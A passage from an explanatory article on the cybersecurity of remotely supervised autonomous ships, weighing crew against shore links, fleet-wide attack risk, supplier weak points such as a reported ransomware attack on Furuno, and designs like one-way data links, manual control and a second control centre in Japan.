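Removing the crew removes the risks they bring aboard but adds a permanent link that can carry commands to the ship. A ship with a small crew and shore support has both sets of risks, so attackers may have more ways in during the transition from crewed to uncrewed operation than before or after it. The crew offset this added risk only if they would notice a strange command and know how to cut the connection.

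Centralised access also makes the worst case larger. Suppose a company has ten ships, and each year an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into each one separately. On average, the company loses control of one ship every ten years. Now suppose the ships themselves are perfectly secure, but an attacker has a 1% chance each year of breaking into the centre and reaching all ten. The average number of ships affected each year is the same, but ten ships out of control at once could overwhelm rescue services, which can usually deal with one.

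Suppliers can also be a common weak point. A security vendor's announcement on the website Sea and Job describes a ransomware attack on Furuno Electric in October 2025 that also disabled backup systems, and an attack by the hacking group Lab Dookhtegan that disabled an entire fleet through its satellite communications platform. The vendor has products to promote, so these accounts need some caution. Furuno makes navigation equipment and was the main developer of the fixed control centre for Japan's autonomous ships. Nothing indicates that the ransomware reached that centre, but the attack shows why a remotely supervised ship's security depends partly on companies that neither own nor operate it.

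### Designs that combine people on board and ashore

An owner could install hardware that sends data from ship to shore but not back. Staff ashore could then compare the ship with others in the fleet and telephone the crew about anything odd, while an intruder in the shore centre would have no way to send steering commands. However, nobody ashore could take over if the crew were ill or under attack. The arrangement seems worthwhile for a ship with several officers, but less so for one with a single watchkeeper, who might collapse.

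Local manual control, by contrast, works even when every connection has failed. The two people on *Marit* can take control of the ship, which may be the main security benefit of keeping them there. They would need regular practice, because people who mostly watch a ship steer itself will lose some of their skill. They would also need a clear rule about when to stop trusting the shore centre, because a crew used to following its instructions may obey even if it orders a turn that makes no sense.

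Visiting crews could join the ship before a narrow channel or a busy harbour, much as pilots do, and leave it in open water. They would add most in confined waters because the software needs several kilometres of room to catch a slow false drift in the ship's position. They would not know what had happened earlier in the voyage, so they should take their own radar and visual fixes before accepting the displayed position. The ship would also need lifesaving equipment and a bridge, which would use up some of the space and weight that an owner hoped to save.

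A second control centre protects against losing the first. Japan has a fixed centre in Nishinomiya and a mobile one on a trailer that a vehicle can tow to safety. The Nippon Foundation presents the trailer as a precaution against natural disasters, but it could also help against attacks, because its main developer was Japan Radio rather than Furuno, and a flaw in one company's equipment may not exist in the other's. A company could test whether its two centres are separate by disconnecting the first completely, including its accounts, and checking whether the second can still bring a ship to a safe stop.
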